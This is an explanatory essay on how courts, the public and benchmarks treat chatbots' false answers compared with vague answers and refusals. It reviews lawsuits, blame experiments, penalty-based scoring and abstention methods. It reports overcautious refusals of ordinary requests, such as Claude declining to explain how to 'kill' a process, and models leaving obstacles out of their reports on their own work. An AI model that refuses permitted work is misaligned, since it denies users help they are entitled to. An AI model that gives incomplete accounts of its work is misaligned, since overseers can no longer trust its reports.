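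Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's statement, and the loss could be calculated from the fares. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for flights that should have cost $979.48, so the tribunal awarded the $650.88 difference, plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

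If the chatbot had replied "Bereavement fares depend on a number of factors", the claim would probably have failed. Moffatt might still have missed the discount, but there would have been no false statement to rely on. A vague reply could support a claim if it misled the customer, for example by implying that no deadline applied. A claim may also be possible if the company had a contractual or professional duty to provide information. But someone suing over an unhelpful reply usually has to show that the company had a duty to say more, and prove what a better answer would have changed.

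A defamation suit depends even more on a definite statement, because the person suing must identify a false claim that damages their reputation. A chatbot that declines to discuss someone makes no such claim. But a false statement doesn't guarantee a win. Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The false answer had done little traceable harm, because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had not believed it.

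The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 after its AI falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled that August. In July 2026, Google failed to get his separate suit against it dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Wulfsohn (2026), in *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google*, reports that the case will move to discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Because Starbuck is a public figure, he must also show "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls Starbuck's theory for proving this "sensational".

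James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that the summaries falsely described him as serving a life sentence and continued to contain false claims long after he complained. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene amended his complaint in October. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is also challenging a German court ruling that held it liable for false claims in AI Overviews.

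These cases show that a false statement gives people something to sue over, though fewer of them show the person suing winning. Even an unsuccessful suit costs the developer money and attracts attention, so developers have a reason to worry about false answers that mostly doesn't apply to unhelpful ones.

### Can an AI's failure to act also lead to a lawsuit?

The lawsuits eight US states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 are the best counterexample. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. But the states also blame OpenAI for what ChatGPT did not say. Their complaints allege that it failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

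The allegation of failing to discourage someone fits the earlier evidence that people are less lenient towards omissions when there is a duty to act. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts needs it to do more than avoid encouraging them. A refusal that changed the subject would contain no false answer but would still leave the person in danger. The victims in such cases are also identifiable, and saved conversations can show what the chatbot failed to say.

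The suits provide weaker evidence about omissions alone, because the states combine omissions with much more active conduct. Their legal basis also involves alleged false statements by the company itself. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states are using consumer protection laws and accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults. Iowa's attorney general said that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while it gives dangerous advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the states win, it may be hard to tell how much the failure to discourage users mattered.

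None of this applies to a chatbot that gives a vague answer, such as "It's a complex issue", to an ordinary factual question. A state would have trouble suing over even a million such answers unless the company had advertised better ones.

### Telescopes, elections and refusals

In a 2023 advertisement, Google's new chatbot, Bard, said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. The mistake had no victim, but it became one of the most famous AI errors of the year. Reuters reported it on 8 February, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

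The error was short, easy to check and embarrassing for a company whose business is finding information. But investors had other reasons to sell. Microsoft had just announced an AI version of its search engine, Bing, and a Google event that day disappointed many people. A few days later, an independent researcher showed that Microsoft's own demonstration had contained false answers, including wrong figures from a company's accounts, but Microsoft's shares did not fall similarly. Investors were probably reacting to fears about Google's position as well as to Bard's error.

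Before the 2024 elections, Google restricted what its chatbot, by then called Gemini, would say about them and had it refer users to Google Search instead. Critics complained, but the restriction caused no comparable fall in Alphabet's shares. Voters could easily look elsewhere, so each refusal probably did them little harm. And because the restriction was a general policy, there was no single embarrassing answer to share.

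Evasive answers can also be embarrassing. In February 2024, users asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Adolf Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that nobody could say definitively. People shared the reply widely because it was noncommittal on a question with an obvious answer. Gemini was also producing historically inaccurate pictures and refusing some requests for pictures of white people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased responses "completely unacceptable", and Alphabet lost roughly $90 billion in value on 26 February. Because of the inaccurate pictures, that reaction can't be attributed to evasion alone, but the reply about Hitler was as easy to quote as any false answer.

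Complaints about overcautious chatbots have otherwise tended to be mocking. Programmers complained that Anthropic's Claude refused to explain how to "kill" a process, an ordinary term for stopping a program. In 2024, an art studio released Goody-2, a parody chatbot that found an ethical objection to every question. Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily, and it advertised fewer refusals in Claude 3. Developers do respond to complaints about unhelpfulness, but here the pressure came from customers who could choose a competitor, not from a court.

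These episodes can't show which failure the public blames more, because journalists and users choose what to report, and they are more likely to report a surprising false answer than another bland one. Mittal and colleagues give the same warning about Reddit, where people may be more likely to post about unusual or frustrating failures. A fair comparison would need a random sample of both failures, including false answers that nobody noticed.

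### Do people blame machines for doing nothing?

Experiments avoid that problem because researchers decide what participants see. Most use a version of the trolley dilemma, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several others or do nothing and let the others die.

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments in which 316 participants judged a human or a robot facing this choice. According to Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, participants blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, which is the usual omission bias, but blamed the robot about equally for both.

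Later experiments found a reversal. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, Malle and Scheutz report three studies in which people blamed robots more for inaction than for action. According to Sundvall and colleagues, this was true only of robots that didn't look human. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared participants in the United States and Japan and found that people in both countries judged a robot more negatively than a human for failing to intervene.

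*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) compared blame for human and robot advisers who recommended either making the sacrifice or doing nothing. Human advisers got almost the same average blame for both recommendations, 3.3 for action and 3.4 for inaction. Robot advisers got 4.2 for action and 5.3 for inaction. The evidence was strong that participants blamed the robot more than the human for recommending inaction, but inconclusive on whether blame differed between the robot's two recommendations.

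If the same pattern applied to chatbots, people might not treat a vague answer as leniently as they often treat human omissions. They may wonder why a company built a machine to answer questions if it won't answer them. But even this experiment didn't test a non-answer, because an adviser who recommends doing nothing is still making a definite recommendation.

Trolley dilemmas are also an awkward test of how people blame inaction, because doing nothing in them means obeying the rule against killing. As Sundvall and colleagues point out, people might therefore blame the robot for following a rule too rigidly rather than for failing to act. In other research that Sundvall and colleagues describe, people judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human nurse for medicating a patient by force, but judged the two equally, or the robot more favourably, when they refused to do it. People can therefore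 view a machine's refusal favourably when the alternative is coercion.

A newer paper, *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), suggests that blame depends more on whether a machine broke a norm than on whether it is a machine. It reports three studies with 628 participants, in which humans and machines contributed independently to a harmful outcome. If so, blame for a false answer or a non-answer should depend on what people expect of the chatbot. People might accept a vague non-answer from a chatbot for general conversation but not from one that a hospital provides for questions about medicines.

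### Who gets the blame for an AI's mistake?

Public blame for a wrong answer could fall on the AI, the company that offers it or the person who used it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about an AI that was told by a user to make money and did so by hacking into bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. But the AI chose the harmful method itself, which makes this case very different from a mistaken answer.

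Other results are less consistent. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants blamed robots less when the robots' conduct led to harm than when it didn't, the opposite of how people usually treat humans. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025) found that people held an AI adviser slightly less responsible than a human one when someone followed its advice. Perhaps some people instead blame whoever built or relied on the machine, especially when harm makes them want to hold someone responsible.

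In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four cases involving AI, such as a harmful weight-loss plan and the loss of a company's data. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company providing the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again.

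The table shows three participants who judged the same case about a leaked manuscript. All three started with 10% of the blame on the victim, 40% on the company, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI.

| What the participant did with the AI's 15% | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Shared it in proportion to the existing blame | 12% | 47% | 41% |
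| Moved blame from the company to the others | 25% | 30% | 45% |

In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%), at least part of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Proportional sharing explains many of these cases, but in 27% of judgements the victim or the user received more than a proportional share. A person who believed a chatbot's false answer could therefore take some of the blame for it, even though the tribunal in Moffatt's case rejected that argument.

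This weakens the link between a scandalous error and blame for the developer. But Nguyen and colleagues' cases all involved harm that had already happened, and none compared a false answer with a refusal. People might blame users even more after a refusal, because the AI had warned them to look elsewhere.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to have directly compared how much people blame an AI for a false answer versus a non-answer. The research on robot advisers comes closest, but both of the advisers' recommendations were definite.

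A good test would start with one harm and change only the reply. Participants would read about a person who takes warfarin, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe, takes it and has a serious bleed. Each participant would see one of these replies:

- "Yes, it's safe."
- "I think it's safe, but I'm not sure."
- "Everyone is different."
- "I am unable to answer that question."
- "I don't know. Ask a pharmacist before you take it."

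Participants would then rate how much they blamed the chatbot, the company and the user, how much compensation the company should pay, and how satisfied they would have been with the reply before the bleed. A second version would replace the chatbot with a pharmacist to test whether people treat machines differently. With about 80 people per reply, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the average omission effect, a *d* of about 0.45. They would need about 390 per reply to detect a *d* of 0.2.

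That design would compare one false answer with one non-answer. To compare one with many, the researchers would ask other participants to judge two chatbots that had caused the same total harm. The first gave a single false answer, and one customer had a bleed. The second gave 10,000 non-answers, and one of those customers had the same bleed. The researchers would also vary whether participants learned the victim's name, saw the exact reply and were told how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly.

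People may blame a false answer more than a vague one because they see it as something the AI did wrong rather than something it failed to do. If so, the false answer should draw more blame even when both victims are named and both records are complete. If the difference arises mainly because harm from false answers is easier to see, it should shrink or disappear when the customer who got the vague answer is equally easy to identify.

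## Do tests of AI models reward guessing or silence?

Most tests of AI models reward guessing, because "I don't know" gets the same zero as a false answer. Developers want high scores, so these tests encourage them to build models that guess. Public blame pushes them the other way, since it probably falls harder on false answers than on non-answers. Some tests now deduct points for errors, and today's top scores on one of them are far higher than those of a year ago.

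### Why a guess always pays

Kalai and colleagues explain where false answers come from and why they persist. A model first learns to predict text, and some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once in the text, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training can teach it to admit ignorance, so Kalai and colleagues don't regard hallucinations as inevitable.

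Tests of AI models reward guessing when they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, is worth taking.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and a guess at any of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. One model abstains on those 40. The other guesses, getting 4 right and 36 wrong.

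| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 60 | −44 |

Scoring AI models only on accuracy can reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

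When Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading guide could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers use scores like these to choose training data and methods, so a change that makes a model more honest can appear to make it worse. Users' ratings also reward guessing, since people rate refusals below false answers.

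### Charging for wrong answers

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* and abstaining earns 0, the pharmacist's threshold formula becomes:

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

A tester who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds *t* can set *L* / (1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives:

*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the 3 as 2.) At a penalty of 3, a model that gets three out of four questions right gains 3 points and loses 3, so it scores the same as if it had stayed silent.

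Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. The main change Kalai and colleagues propose is to state the penalty in the question. A model that is 60% sure should answer if an error loses 1 point and abstain if it loses 3, so it can't know which to do unless it is told the penalty. The right penalty also varies with the subject, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

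In 2026 they tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple fix for hallucinations, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows results per 100 SimpleQA questions, with the number of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right without the fix | Right with it | Wrong without the fix | Wrong with it |
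|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The fix lowers all four models' accuracy but raises their scores if each error loses a point. GPT-5's score then rises from 5 to 28. The fix also gave better results when the question stated the penalty. With it, Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 right answers and avoided 19 wrong ones, which is a good trade for someone taking warfarin but not for someone playing a quiz.

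The models also answered too often. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the fix, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A test that states the stakes therefore can't show whether a model would recognise them without being told. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves no suitable category for "I think it's safe, but I'm not sure". And if a grader counts "Everyone is different" as abstaining, this empty hedge gets the same score as a plain "I don't know", which is more useful to the asker.

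### Grading the confidence itself

A proper scoring rule avoids some of these problems by grading the probability a model states. With the Brier score, the expected penalty for stating *p* when the true chance is *q* can be rearranged as:

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part reflects how uncertain the answer really is, and no choice of words can reduce it. The second part is the price of misstating the uncertainty. If the true chance of being right is 70%, the expected penalties are:

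| Stated confidence | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 + 0 = 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30 |

The rule penalises an uninformative estimate of 50%, and it penalises false certainty more heavily. A threshold test can't make these distinctions, because it treats a model that is 76% sure exactly like one that is 99% sure.

A model scored only on the Brier score could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence in it and receive a perfect score. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by training models with a reward that gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model states that chance, the expected reward is *q* − *q*(1 − *q*), or *q*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore does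 best by choosing that answer and stating its real chance of being right.

### Where the tests stand in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced one of the main tests that penalise wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, created the test, which covers subjects such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that declines every question scores 0.

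When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. By spring 2026, the most accurate model, GPT-5.5, answered 57% of questions correctly. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, with a net score of 20, which implies that it answered about 37% of questions wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first with 33.

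Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows how much models have improved since. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and is right 79% of the time, which implies that about 12% of its responses are wrong. The improvement is larger than the scores suggest, because the new version removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

Much of the progress comes from knowing more. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right. Fable 5.2's scores imply that when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%. But a model can have a low rate and still know little, since one that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

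The net score is also a compromise. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 50%. That threshold is reasonable for trivia but too low for the customer in the pharmacy example, whose threshold was 70%.

Most developers care more about overall rankings than about any single test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in the company's overall index and avoiding hallucinations 5%. VentureBeat reported that an earlier version gave each 6.25%, so the part that rewards abstaining has shrunk.

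Even a 5% weight can discourage some guessing. Suppose a model gets 1,500 of the 3,000 questions right and 750 wrong, and declines 750. If it instead guessed on 100 of the declined questions and got 60 right, its accuracy would rise by 2 percentage points, but its hallucination rate would rise from 50% to about 55%. It would gain 0.20 points on the index for accuracy and lose 0.24 for hallucination. For this model, a guess raises its expected index score only if it is more than about two thirds likely to be right. But other parts of the index give nothing for abstaining. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions that counts for 10% of the index, gives credit only for right answers.

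Scores can also depend heavily on how testers treat refusals unrelated to doubt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, refused questions on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because of Anthropic's safety policies. It scored 93.18% and came second when another Claude model answered the refused questions, but scored 55.56% and came 94th when the testers counted refusals as failures. Someone choosing a model for laboratory work might want both figures, but a ranking shows only one.

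### What do prompting and training achieve?

Developers and users can encourage a model to abstain without retraining it. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I-CALM*. They told a model to state its confidence, told it how many points each outcome would earn (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know"), and gave it five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever the model abstained, they made it guess to find out how many right answers it had withheld. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts.

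| Instructions | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 81% |

I-CALM removed about 32 wrong answers and 9 right ones per 100 questions. Simply inviting the model to say "I don't know" made its remaining answers more reliable but led it to withhold more than half of its right answers. A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, answered only 0.2% of the questions when given the same invitation.

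I-CALM's full set of instructions wasn't always necessary. With GPT-5 mini, showing only the answers in which the model stated the most confidence worked slightly better than I-CALM when both gave the same number of answers. I-CALM did better with the other two models in the main comparison.

Models also don't seem to calculate from the announced points when they should answer. Under I-CALM's points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for errors from 1 to 100, which should have stopped the model answering unless its confidence was above 99%. The share of wrong answers stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut the share to about 29%. But the model still answered some questions, even though abstaining always scored more, since a right answer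 was still worth only 1 point.

Training a separate checker can save more right answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports experiments from October 2026 with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. The researchers trained a second copy to judge whether each proposed answer was right, and showed the answer only if its estimated chance exceeded a threshold. They tested thresholds of 65% and 85% on 2,000 trivia questions. The averages per 100 questions were roughly:

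| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model the threshold | 45 | 34 | 21 |
| Filtering by the model's own assessment | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Filtering with the trained checker | 26 | 4 | 69 |

The checker removed nearly all the wrong answers, but it also removed about 19 right ones. It kept about 10 more right answers than the simpler filter, without letting through more errors.

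The checker did less well on NQ-Open, a different set of questions. The model answered fewer than 10 in 100 of them and got 43% of those answers wrong, so it would have scored better in the study by declining every question. The researchers had trained and adjusted the checker using only the first kind of question. They also tried to teach the model to abstain by rewarding it for good decisions, but the results varied too much between training runs to show a benefit.

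The automatic grading may have made the models look worse than they were. A person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 the grader had marked wrong were right. The sample was deliberately varied, so this isn't an estimate of the overall error rate. Correcting those cases barely changed the main result on trivia.

### Does a model's stated confidence track its accuracy?

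A model's stated confidence is often only a weak indication of whether its answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Each model then had to choose between giving its answer to an imaginary user and replacing it with "I don't know". The models were not told about this choice before they rated their confidence.

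Kumaran then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50%. For four models that answered without extended reasoning, the result for numerical ratings was between 51% and 68%. The probabilities the models calculated for the possible answers did better, at 62% to 80%, but users usually can't see those. In one case the numerical ratings were almost useless, because the model gave 100 out of 100 to more than 98% of its answers.

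The ratings were generally better at predicting whether the model would keep its answer than whether the answer was right. The same was true of four reasoning models. A high confidence figure from an AI may therefore be a better sign that the AI will keep its answer than that the answer is true. But the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

Checking a model's stated confidence against known answers can correct that confidence. The Qwen3-14B study measured confidence using the model's own True-or-False assessment of each answer. On the trivia questions, its Brier score was 0.314, worse than the 0.25 for saying "50%" every time. Adjusting the confidence figures using 500 other questions improved the score to 0.189, and the trained checker reached 0.154. The adjustment made the model's confidence more realistic but didn't change which answers it was more confident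 about, and the checker was needed to improve that ranking.

### What do developers tell their models to do?

Developers' published rules treat silence more favourably than most tests do. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking conflicts with any test that scores both a wrong answer and no answer as zero. Its placing of hedged errors above confident ones agrees with the witness experiments, in which people forgave an error more readily when the speaker had admitted doubt.

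Kalai and colleagues point out that ranking no answer above a wrong one doesn't settle how confident a model should be before it answers. Any penalty above zero for wrong answers fits this ranking, so a developer could follow it with a confidence threshold of 1% or 99%.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It says Claude should express calibrated confidence and generally avoid being deliberately vague, but that openly declining to answer doesn't have to be vague. It also warns that too much caution has real downsides. Under these rules, "I am unable to answer that question" can be acceptable where "Everyone is different" is not. The rules are closer to process accountability than the tests are, because they cover how a model handles uncertainty as well as whether its answer is right.

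Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, its coding tool, substantially reduced the problem. Leaving out an obstacle makes the work look more complete than it is without making the report vaguer, so it could mislead a user as much as a confident error would.

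### Do models prefer inaction?

Models can also show a version of omission bias when they give moral advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when a person's own interests conflicted with the common good. They also favoured inaction more strongly than people did when a better overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule.

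A preference for inaction can be hard to distinguish from a habit of saying "no", because answering "no" to "Should I do this?" means not acting. In a second study, with 474 people, the researchers therefore reworded the questions so that "no" sometimes meant acting. The models still favoured inaction, but most were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse with the wording. People didn't show the bias towards "no". Both biases also appeared in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

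Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and found that the biases probably came from that training. If so, developers may be training models to be cautious about moral choices while tests push them to be bold about facts. But the study used models from 2024 and earlier, and later training may have changed the pattern.

This advice is definite, like the robot advisers' recommendations, so it isn't evidence that models give vague answers to factual questions. It also may not protect a developer from blame, since people blamed robot advisers more than human ones for recommending inaction.
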